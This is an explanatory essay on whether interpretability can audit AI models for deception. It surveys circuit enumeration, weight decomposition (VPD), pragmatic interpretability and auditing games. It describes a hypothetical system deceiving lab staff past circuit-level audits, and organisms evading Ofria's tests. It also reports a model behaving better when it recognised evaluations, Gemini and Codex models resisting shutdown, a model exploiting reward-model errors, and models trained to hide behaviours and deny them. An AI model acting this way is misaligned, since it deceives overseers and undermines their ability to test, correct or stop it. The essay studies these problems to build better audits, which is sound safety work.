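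A list of features would not catch this deception. A map of the circuits would include the graph search, correctly labelled, and the habit of restating problems, but both have plenty of honest uses. They are deceptive here because of the particular graph being searched, which exists only in the activations while the system works on this problem.

Route-planning software works in a similar way. Its code finds the path with the lowest total penalty through any map. Given a map that assigns a high penalty to police checkpoints, it will return a route that avoids them. Someone could understand every line of the code without finding a routine for avoiding police, because the code doesn't contain one.

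The enumerators' claim about circuits fails as a test of safety for a system like the one Soares describes. Such a system could have no deception feature feeding into the circuits that write the instructions and still deceive the staff. A harmful behaviour does not need a recognisable circuit of its own when general-purpose circuits can produce it from the right data.

Knowledge of circuits could still help while the system is running. Information about how carefully the staff check instructions had to enter the graph somewhere, and a monitor that could read the system's features might detect the system using this information to make plans. Soares describes a similar approach, in which developers restrict the subjects a system can think about, flag any new combination of methods that suddenly makes success look more likely, and have many people review the flags. He thinks this would take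 a far deeper understanding of the system than developers seem to expect. His alternative is to build a system whose goals deception really wouldn't serve.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the system would use something as exotic as graph search when it had more mundane ways around the block. Soares agreed the question was fair but didn't answer it. The question matters for auditing because a mundane workaround might use circuits that auditors would recognise.

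*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* supports Soares with a case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from reproducing faster over time. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so some passed the test.

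These organisms didn't think at all, so deception doesn't require deceptive thoughts. But the two tricks differ in how easily an auditor could find them by studying the organism's program, which matters for the argument about circuits. The first needs a mechanism that detects the test and halts reproduction, and someone who understood the program could find it. The second needs only some randomness in the rate of reproduction. Nothing in the program refers to the test, and the randomness is deceptive only because of how Ofria tested, so an auditor with a map of the organism wouldn't recognize the trick without also knowing about the test.

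### Are models too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. The paper, published in May 2025, was a reply to Amodei, who had written a month earlier that interpretability had "a real chance of success". It argues that neural networks are complex systems like the weather or the brain, with countless weak connections between huge numbers of parts, and that scientists don't explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for instance, don't track individual molecules.

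Part of the argument is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the rare cases, where many of the risks are.

The other part is about results. Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that looked promising and then disappointed:

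- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to quite different sentences.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion parameters used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance.

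They recommend working from the top down instead, with patterns of activity across many neurons that developers can measure and change directly.

The second and third examples are direct evidence about whether explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole, since an account that seemed right on one set of inputs failed on another. The saliency maps are evidence against a particular tool. Several methods gave poor explanations, but good ones could still exist.

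The argument about length is weaker than it looks, because an auditor doesn't need to hold the whole explanation in mind, just as an engineer doesn't need to remember every line of an operating system. An explanation would be enough if people, or software they trust, could check its parts one at a time. Rare cases are still a problem, because the rare parts are the ones a summary will leave out.

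Bushnaq gave a reason to expect that the algorithm a network runs has a shorter description than the list of its weights. A model with 175 billion adjustable numbers could in principle memorise its training data. A polynomial with that many coefficients would do so and then fail badly on any new text. Language models do well on new text, and statistical theory implies that a fitted function can do well on new data only if it is in some sense simple.

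He compared the task to recording every transistor in a laptop. The laptop runs several programs that barely interact, each made of routines that someone can understand separately, but in the recording everything seems to affect everything else. Researchers who study neurons one by one may be making the same mistake as someone who asks which transistor belongs to the web browser.

Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but objected that a short description may not be one people can understand, since a description a thousand times shorter than a terabyte is still a gigabyte. Bushnaq himself called it a leap of faith to assume that the simple description would look like an algorithm with separate steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a similar assumption,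 that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, thinks the comparison with other complex systems should encourage researchers, because people built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, which biologists can't do with a cell (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, 2025). But he wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story to offer on safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, OpenAI found the problem by looking at the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as was publicly known, circuit analysis played no part.

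### Counting the interactions

Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had 34 million entries. If any two entries might have an effect together that neither has alone, there are about 5.8 × 10^14 pairs to consider, and far more groups of three.

| Items to check | Number | Time at one billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries | 3.4 × 10^7 | 0.03 seconds |
| Pairs | 5.8 × 10^14 | about a week |
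| Groups of three | 6.6 × 10^21 | about 200,000 years |

A person checking one pair per second would need 18 million years. A computer could check every pair if each check only required looking up a weight, but not if it required running the model. The count also leaves out all the connections between layers, because this dictionary covers a single point in the network.

These are counts of possible interactions. The number that matter might be far smaller, and that depends on how the network is organised.

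### When parts can be studied separately

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if it divides into groups of parts with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Simon accepted that a complex system is more than the sum of its parts, but only in the practical sense that working out the whole from the parts is hard. It is much easier in a nearly decomposable system.

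His example is a building that exchanges no heat with the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, but the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. Once a room has evened out, one thermometer is enough to measure its temperature.

In Simon's illustration, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 within a room and only 1 or 2 through a wall. In a simple case with two rooms of two cubicles each, joined by a single link with a rate of 2, temperature differences within a room shrink about 100 times as fast as the difference between the rooms. If a difference within a room halves in an hour, the difference between the rooms takes about four days to halve. If the link through the wall also had a rate of 100, most of this gap in speed would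 disappear and the rooms would no longer behave as units.

Simon concluded more generally that each group behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and that over long periods the others affect it only in aggregate, as a neighbouring room does through its average temperature.

Most of the objections would be much weaker if networks were like this. If the 34 million features fell into 34,000 groups of 1,000, there would be about 17 billion pairs within groups and 580 million pairs of groups, roughly 33,000 times fewer in total than without the groups. To learn how the network uses a feature, researchers would mostly need to study the other features in its group. Vaintrob's separation between levels is the same idea, with each level affecting the next through a few summary quantities.

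There are reasons to doubt that neural networks are nearly decomposable, though. Simon pointed out that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, and that the fraction shrinks as the links between groups are required to be weaker. He thought they were still common in nature, because complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. Training doesn't obviously work like that, since it can adjust all of a network's weights at once. Superposition also links unrelated features, and according to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, this interference may account for many of the weights between them.

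Simon also warned that people might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that lack this structure. Researchers may have explained certain mechanisms because those were the easiest to separate from the rest of the network. If so, the explained mechanisms are not a representative sample of the network.

Weak links can also add up. Suppose 1,000 active features outside a group each change the group's input by 0.01. If the changes are randomly positive or negative, they typically total about 0.3. If they all have the same sign, they total 10. The outside features might therefore barely affect the group when the model is given a typical input, but overwhelm it when the input is unusual.

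Near-decomposability is weakest as an answer to Soares. The rooms in Simon's building affect each other only through heat, which an average temperature summarizes. In Soares's story, one part of the system passes another a detailed graph of the laboratory and its staff, and the deception depends on those details. Auditors of such a system would have to show both that the connections between its parts are weak and that whatever passes along them is simple enough to check.

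## The case for splitting the weights into parts whose explanations combine

Nobody knows beforehand how to divide a neural network into parts the way Simon's building is divided into rooms. Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious candidates, but a single computation often spreads across several of them. Bushnaq and colleagues try to find the parts by training. Their method splits a network's weights into small pieces and adjusts the pieces until only a few matter on any one input. To merge explanations of different inputs, they require that the rest can be removed in any combination.

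### Why split the weights?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey work, compares this to studying a program through the values of its variables while it runs, without reading the source code, which corresponds to the weights.

The team also objects that a transcoder has a different shape from the layer it imitates and is usually much wider, so it can carry out computations that the layer couldn't. Someone who finds an interesting transcoder feature therefore doesn't know which weights to change to alter the behaviour. Auditors also need to predict what the original network will do on unfamiliar text, which is hard to do from the transcoder.

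Splitting the weights into parts avoids this mismatch, because every combination of the parts is a set of weights the original network could have had. The method also works on attention layers, which researchers have struggled to decompose with sparse dictionaries.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It split a network's weights into components that added up to the original, keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible on any one input. But each component was as large as the whole network, so storing 1,000 of them took 1,000 times the memory. A second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, used much smaller components and tested them by removing some at random. It worked mainly on toy models. The third, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD),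 appeared in April 2026 and was the first to cover a whole language model.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ + Δ

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. Bushnaq and colleagues call this product a parameter subcomponent. It measures how much of the pattern v the incoming activations contain, then outputs the pattern u multiplied by that amount. For example, if v = (1, 0, 1) and u = (0, 2), the activations (3, 5, 1) give 3 + 1 = 4, and the subcomponent outputs 4 × (0, 2) = (0, 8).

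The remainder Δ holds whatever the pieces miss, so the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to W. This meets the method's first requirement, that the decomposition be faithful to the parameters. Training pushes the remainder towards zero.

A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share directions through superposition. But this also allows endless ways to split the same matrix. The other three requirements narrow the choice by asking that the decomposition be minimal, mechanistically faithful and simple.

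### Deciding which pieces matter

A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives every piece an importance score between 0 and 1 at each token position. A piece that scores 1 has to stay, while one that scores 0 could be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To keep the decomposition minimal, training penalises the total of the scores, so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

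The scoring network's published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model it was trained to describe. Auditors would therefore depend on an unexplained network to identify which pieces matter, although they can test its scores on any particular input by removing pieces.

VPD runs such tests throughout training. It multiplies each piece by a mask

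m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the piece's score and r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with a score of 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with a score of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The remainder always has a score of 0. The output should stay close to the original model's whatever the values of r, and this is what the team means by mechanistic faithfulness.

Pieces count as unimportant only if removing any combination of them, not just all of them at once, leaves the model's output unchanged. Suppose one piece raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the probability, so both count as important.

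Nobody can try every combination, since 10,000 removable pieces can be combined in about 10^3,010 ways, even without partial removals. The stochastic version sampled combinations at random, which estimates the average error well but can badly underestimate the worst one. When the team trained a decomposition this way, they still found removals that made the model's predictions worse than random.

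VPD therefore adds an adversary, a search procedure that repeatedly adjusts the values of r in whichever direction increases the error. Training then updates the pieces and their scores to reduce that error, and the search resumes from where it left off. VPD also keeps the random removals, partly so that training doesn't improve the worst case while making the average case worse.

The last requirement, simplicity, needs a separate penalty because two unrelated circuits can share one rank-one piece. Suppose such a piece matters at 500 of 1,000 token positions, 250 for each circuit. Splitting it in two leaves the total of the scores unchanged, so the minimality penalty doesn't favour the split. VPD therefore adds a penalty of n × log₂(1 + n) for each piece, where n is the number of positions at which it matters. Because this grows slightly faster than n, the shared piece has a penalty of about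 4,480, while the two separate pieces total about 3,990, so training favours the split. The team isn't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

### Why a lookup table fails the test

The lookup table described earlier, with one made-up component per training input, meets every requirement except mechanistic faithfulness. For example, a very small network with weights (1, 1) adds its two inputs. Its training inputs are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the correct output for both is 3.

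| Components switched on | Combined weights | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, made up for (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| B, made up for (2, 1) | (0, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| A and B | (3, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| A, B and a leftover of (−2, −2) | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The three components add up to the true weights, and on each training input one of them is enough to give the right answer. But neither A nor B computes the sum of the two numbers, since each ignores one of them. On the new input (4, 1), where the answer is 5, A gives 12 and B gives 3.

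Components A and B fail when both are present. If B were unimportant on (1, 2), switching it on alongside A would leave the answer at 3, but the answer changes to 9. The adversary would find this combination immediately.

A faithful decomposition has one component, (1, 0), for the first number and another, (0, 1), for the second. The first component alone gives the right answer on the input (5, 0), and the second alone gives the right answer on (0, 4). Together they give the right answer on both inputs and on (4, 1).

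Bushnaq and colleagues put their condition for merging explanations in symbols. If f(x | S) is the network's output on input x with only the pieces in the set S, and S₁ and S₂ explain its behaviour on x₁ and x₂, then

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

where S₁ ∪ S₂ contains every piece that is in either set.

This union condition follows from the rule about removals. The combined set contains every piece that matters on x₁, plus some labeled unimportant there, and under the rule those extra pieces make no difference. Errors also don't build up as explanations are combined. If the output on x₁ stays within a certain tolerance whichever unimportant pieces are present, it stays within the same tolerance when the explanation of x₁ is merged with 1,000 others.

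This is the method's main attraction for an audit, because people could study a network one narrow task at a time and keep what they had learned. But the condition applies to the weights, and it ensures that the merged pieces produce the right outputs on the inputs already studied. People still have to work out what the merged pieces do and whether that explanation holds for inputs they haven't studied.

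### Results on a small language model

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. The method had 38,912 pieces available and used just under 10,000. On average, 205 of them mattered at any one token position.

The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all the pieces but no remainder, 2.84 with random removals, and 2.94 with only the pieces that scored above zero. The model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the selected pieces lose much of what it learned later. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. When one with 16 million entries stood in for a single layer of GPT-4, the model's performance fell to the level it had reached after 10% of its training.

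Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD had the lower loss under each of three ways of counting them. But the setup gave VPD an advantage, because VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the team trained both on the same objectives, VPD no longer had the lower loss, though its results depended less on the choice of objective than the transcoders' did.

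The methods differed most clearly in how many parts they used when given more. Transcoders used nearly all of their entries whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half, one, two or four times the usual number. This is relevant to Smith's example of a dictionary that invents entries such as "red circle" and "red square". Under VPD's rule, switching on the supposedly unimportant "red square" piece beside "red circle" would write "red" twice and change the output.

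Although the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves differ between runs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compares full decompositions of this model from different random starting points. Matched pieces had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. Part of the difference may be harmless, since a mechanism that needs two pieces can be divided in many ways, just as many pairs of axes describe the same plane. But an auditor who lists the pieces individually would get a noticeably different list from each run.

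In the attention layers, most pieces spread over several heads. One pair, a piece from the matrix that forms queries and one from the matrix that forms keys, makes the model attend to the preceding few tokens. Both pieces matter at more than 96% of token positions. Removing the pair's contribution made attention to recent tokens collapse in all of the layer's heads that had attended strongly to them. Studying only the head best known for this behaviour would have missed part of the mechanism.

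### The princess and her crown

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team first searched for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her" on its own, and found six. When they also required the set to withstand an adversary, the search left 150.

| Pieces present | Six-piece set | 150-piece set |
|---|---|---|
| Only the set | 0.895 | 1.000 |
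| The set, with random removals of the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| The set, with adversarial removals of the rest | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that the princess is female forward to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns that could follow it. The set also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But it is more confident than the full model, which is a warning sign. It leaves out the pieces that suppress other words, so the adversary can switch on computations that favour those words without opposition.

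A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly while leaving out most of what the behaviour depends on. The team suspects that many published circuits have this weakness, because researchers found them without using an adversary. The 150-piece set is also incomplete, since the probability still falls to 0.443, and the team didn't try to explain all of it.

Explanations of similar sentences can share many pieces. For "The prince lost his crown", the team found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence, at the same token positions. When they ran the princess sentence with only the six most important pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns, which studying the princess sentence alone might not have revealed.

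### Changing one piece by hand

A correct description of a piece should let researchers predict the effect of changing it. The team tested this on a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They left v alone, so the piece would respond to the same text as before, and replaced u with a pattern that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

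Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model by training a small addition to its weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA produced the surprised faces with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. They say they picked this example because the model had a few pieces that seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit is still useful evidence, because it had the effect one would expect from their description of the piece.

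### How much should the adversary be able to do?

The union condition is only as reliable as the claim that unimportant pieces can be removed. The team tested that claim by giving the adversary more steps to search for harmful removals. They measured the damage as the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's, which is zero when the two agree.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
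|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 320 steps, the adversary has found supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal makes the model far worse than random guessing.

These are the worst removals the search could find. Merging two explanations involves a much more ordinary combination of pieces that matter on real inputs. So the 40.2 doesn't show that merging fails, but it does mean that nobody can assume it works. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough, and suggest that future adversaries concentrate on the combinations that arise in merging.

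Demanding complete robustness would cause a different problem, because a good decomposition would fail the test. Idle circuits share weights with the active ones, so each adds a little noise. Like the weak links between groups in the previous section, these contributions mostly cancel, but an adversary can prevent that by removing only the negative ones. With a million idle circuits that each add 0.01 or −0.01, the total is typically about 10, and the adversary can raise it to about 5,000.

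When the team evaluates a decomposition, the adversary must use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tune them to the noise in any one text. This leaves open how much robustness to require. As a practical standard, the team proposes that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make, on the inputs they care about.

That standard suits someone who edits a model, because they choose which pieces to remove. It suits an auditor less well, because the auditor's conclusion has to hold for inputs that other people choose.

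### Merging explanations in practice

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested merging directly. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, looks only for the pieces that matter on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. It also trains on ordinary text, so that the pieces don't interfere with unrelated behaviour. They applied it to the same four-layer model with two prompts from Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd".

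If explanations combine, a joint run on both prompts should find the same pieces as separate runs on each. The joint run found 77 pieces, and 69 of them closely matched pieces from the single-prompt runs. Of these 69, 18 matched pieces from the numpy run only, 19 from the pandas run only, and 32 from both.

This is encouraging, but the two prompts differ by a single word, which is about the easiest case possible. The pieces also depend on the data used to find them. In the full decomposition of the same model, the two prompts activate at least 1,708 pieces. The targeted method finds far fewer because it can combine pieces that always occur together in those two prompts. An explanation built from a few prompts may therefore need reworking before it fits an account of the whole model.

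Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings, and found 248 pieces for the two prompts. Removing the pieces specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and barely affected other text. They then swapped the output patterns within two pairs of pieces, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The training does not reward successful swaps, and they tried only these two pairs. Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for methods that intervene on it and measure the change in behaviour, as the swap does.

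### What the pieces can miss

The list of important pieces may omit some of the model's mechanisms. If two mechanisms do the same job, the network needs only one of them to give the right output, so a method that rewards short lists may report one and drop the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this on a toy transformer in which either of two attention layers could copy a number. The decomposition missed many of the pieces involved. They also saw preliminary signs of the problem when they looked for everything the four-layer model uses to predict CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Someone who used such a list to remove a harmful mechanism might leave a working duplicate behind.

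A hidden trigger is harder still. Segerie predicted that a dictionary built without the trigger phrase would have no entry for the behaviour it sets off. VPD has one advantage here, because its pieces and the remainder add up to the model's weights. That sum must include the weights behind the hidden behaviour, even if no text in the data activates them. But if removing those weights never changes an output during training, nothing in that training favours collecting them into a recognisable piece. They could be in the remainder, among the thousands of pieces that never seem to matter, or mixed into pieces with innocent labels.

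### A test on larger models

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method. They gave a language model four texts that activated one piece of a matrix and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

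| Model | VPD | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

On the two largest models, the VPD pieces were no easier, or only barely easier, to recognise than chance would predict. When Cao and colleagues made edits by removing the VPD pieces that most affected a chosen feature, the change was no more specific to that feature than when they removed random pieces.

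They blame the distance between a matrix and the model's final output. VPD learns largely from changes in that output, and in a deep network this signal has to pass back through many layers. Their own method learns from the matrix's output and ties each piece to a feature in the activations. Giving VPD a similar local signal made its pieces more recognisable, but on the two larger models recognition stayed close to chance.

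Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD usually needs extensive tuning for each new model, so better settings might have helped. Ignoring pieces with low scores made little difference on the larger models, though it had greatly improved VPD's results on the four-layer model. Until someone gets VPD to work on the larger models, its good results apply only to small ones.

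The rival method doesn't fill this gap in the case for combining explanations. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, but left both out because the effects were mixed or harmful. Their pieces are much easier to recognise in a model with eight billion parameters, but the training doesn't make explanations based on them combine.

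## The case for auditing with partial understanding

Companies release large language models every few months, and nobody has a complete explanation of any of them. The people deciding whether to release a model can't wait for a full list of its features, or for a way of splitting the weights that works on models that large. Some researchers therefore argue for using incomplete explanations. An auditor would use them to find possible problems, check each one by other means, and make no promises about problems the search didn't find.

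The best-known advocate of this position is Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His team once aimed to reverse engineer networks completely, but in December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up that aim. The team urged other researchers to judge their methods by whether they help with a task that has measurable results.

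### Why settle for less than certainty?

Nanda used to believe that interpretability could make safety checks on powerful AI highly reliable, because a deceptive system can give its overseers any answer they want to hear, but faking the computation behind the answer would be much harder. He now thinks this argument accounts for the deep flaws in testing behaviour but not for equally deep ones in interpretability. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He doubts that, without a major breakthrough, either method will meet that standard for systems far more intelligent than people.

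One of Nanda's reasons is that nobody knows how much of a model an auditor has to understand before failing to find a deception circuit is evidence that there isn't one. It could be 90%, 99% or 99.99%. Another is that models seem to have a clean, understandable part and a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he can't be sure. His team thinks interpretability research has so far succeeded on the clean part and made little progress on the rest. If his guess is wrong, some important abilities, possibly including deception, will be in the part auditors understand least.

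A method that misses many problems is still worth using if it catches some that other methods miss. Suppose a behavioural test misses 30% of problems and an internal check misses 40%. If the misses are independent, only 12% of problems get past both, so adding the internal check cuts the misses by more than half even though it is the worse of the two. If the internal check misses everything that the behavioural test misses, it adds nothing. Nanda suggests combining methods by using probes, which take little compute, to screen everything a model does, and passing anything suspicious to a slower check, such as another language model that reads the first one's written reasoning.

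A partial explanation can also be useful when it is wrong. If a model's features suggest that it favours one supplier over another, an auditor can test this by asking it to compare the two. A false lead wastes some time. The conclusion that a model has no hidden preference is harder to check.

### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

The DeepMind team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. It had measured progress mainly by how well an autoencoder's dictionary reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active entries. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would let an auditor do. The team concluded that it had learned little in the six months after "Towards Monosemanticity" about whether dictionaries could make any activation understandable.

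The researchers learned more from trying the dictionaries on specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable entries would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text than a probe trained directly on the activations, but this was mostly false. Dictionaries also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. In a study of classifiers for personal information, dictionaries did better overall but worse on the English data.

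The failed prediction is a problem for auditing a model from a list of features, because such an audit relies on each feature keeping its meaning when the inputs change. The failure isn't conclusive, since a classifier can also fail because the dictionary lacks the right feature or because the researchers picked the wrong ones.

Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers used them to find, for example, that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team now recommends them for this kind of open-ended search, which doesn't need a complete dictionary of features. When researchers already have a concept in mind, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead.

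### Checks on models before release

The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. When they subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

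This was enough to show that nobody could rely on the 0%. The true rate may also differ from 8%, because the vector only partly solved the problem and the model may still have recognised some of the tests. The vector might also have represented concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the behaviour the researchers saw. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely here but says researchers should check for it.

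In *Our Pivot to Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods. Sparse autoencoders did not beat the steering vector, although researchers had built them partly to find cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for a close match, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

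The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, but a description that mentions a test gives auditors something to investigate. If no description mentions a test, the model may still have recognised one.

Some investigations don't require looking at a model's internals. The DeepMind team studied a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solves a series of maths problems and learns that it will be shut down before finishing. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this clarification. The explanation was right for Gemini in that setting but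 didn't carry over to every other model.

### The reply from those who want full understanding

Richard Ngo raised much the same objection to the DeepMind team's approach as he had to Segerie's demand for practical uses. He added that important discoveries often come from curiosity. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked out the theory.

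The team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to keep working that way. But it thinks curiosity already attracts more researchers to basic science than the results justify. It advises researchers to explore for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then check whether their findings help with any measurable task. Two weeks is very short for the kind of discovery Ngo has in mind, though the team allows researchers to continue if they make a deliberate decision to.

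*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, objects to how pragmatists measure success. It argues that studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, yet the results have to compete with those of behavioural tests, which don't require that study. Projects therefore survive if they score well, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding of the model. The reply criticises natural language autoencoders because researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the describing model can describe thoughts that the original model never had.

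Partial understanding also leaves some practical needs unmet. Amodei wants interpretability to help set bounds on the errors a model could make, so that people can use the model where even a few mistakes would be very harmful. Partial understanding can't provide such a bound, because the next error may come from a part of the model that nobody has examined. Another need arises in mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

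The ambitious side also has some new grounds for hope. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons in today's models directly, without first training a dictionary to untangle them. If so, some of the disappointing results may have come from the dictionaries rather than the networks. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field, and a laboratory can pursue both. But an auditor who has to report next month can use only the methods that already work.

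### A game with a planted objective

Pragmatists ask people to judge them by results, so their case depends on whether auditors with partial explanations find problems. Researchers usually test this with a game in which one group plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic researchers ran a game of this kind in 2025. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them. Reward models make mistakes, for example by scoring a recipe higher because it contains chocolate. The researchers first taught a language model about a list of such errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others on the list that the training had never rewarded. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

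Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover the objective.

The game showed that people can uncover an objective that a model doesn't reveal in ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data. A small fraction of that data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, and the DeepMind team points out that some of the winning solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. In later work that partly answers this objection, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI auditors with natural language autoencoders could succeed at an automated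 version of the task without access to the training data.

There was also only one model to investigate. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers, notes that with so few test models, nobody can tell whether a tool works in general or only on models built like that one.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly arguing against AI regulation. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or made-up documents, then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The models made from documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before they were trained not to confess, and on about 2% after the stronger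 form of that training.

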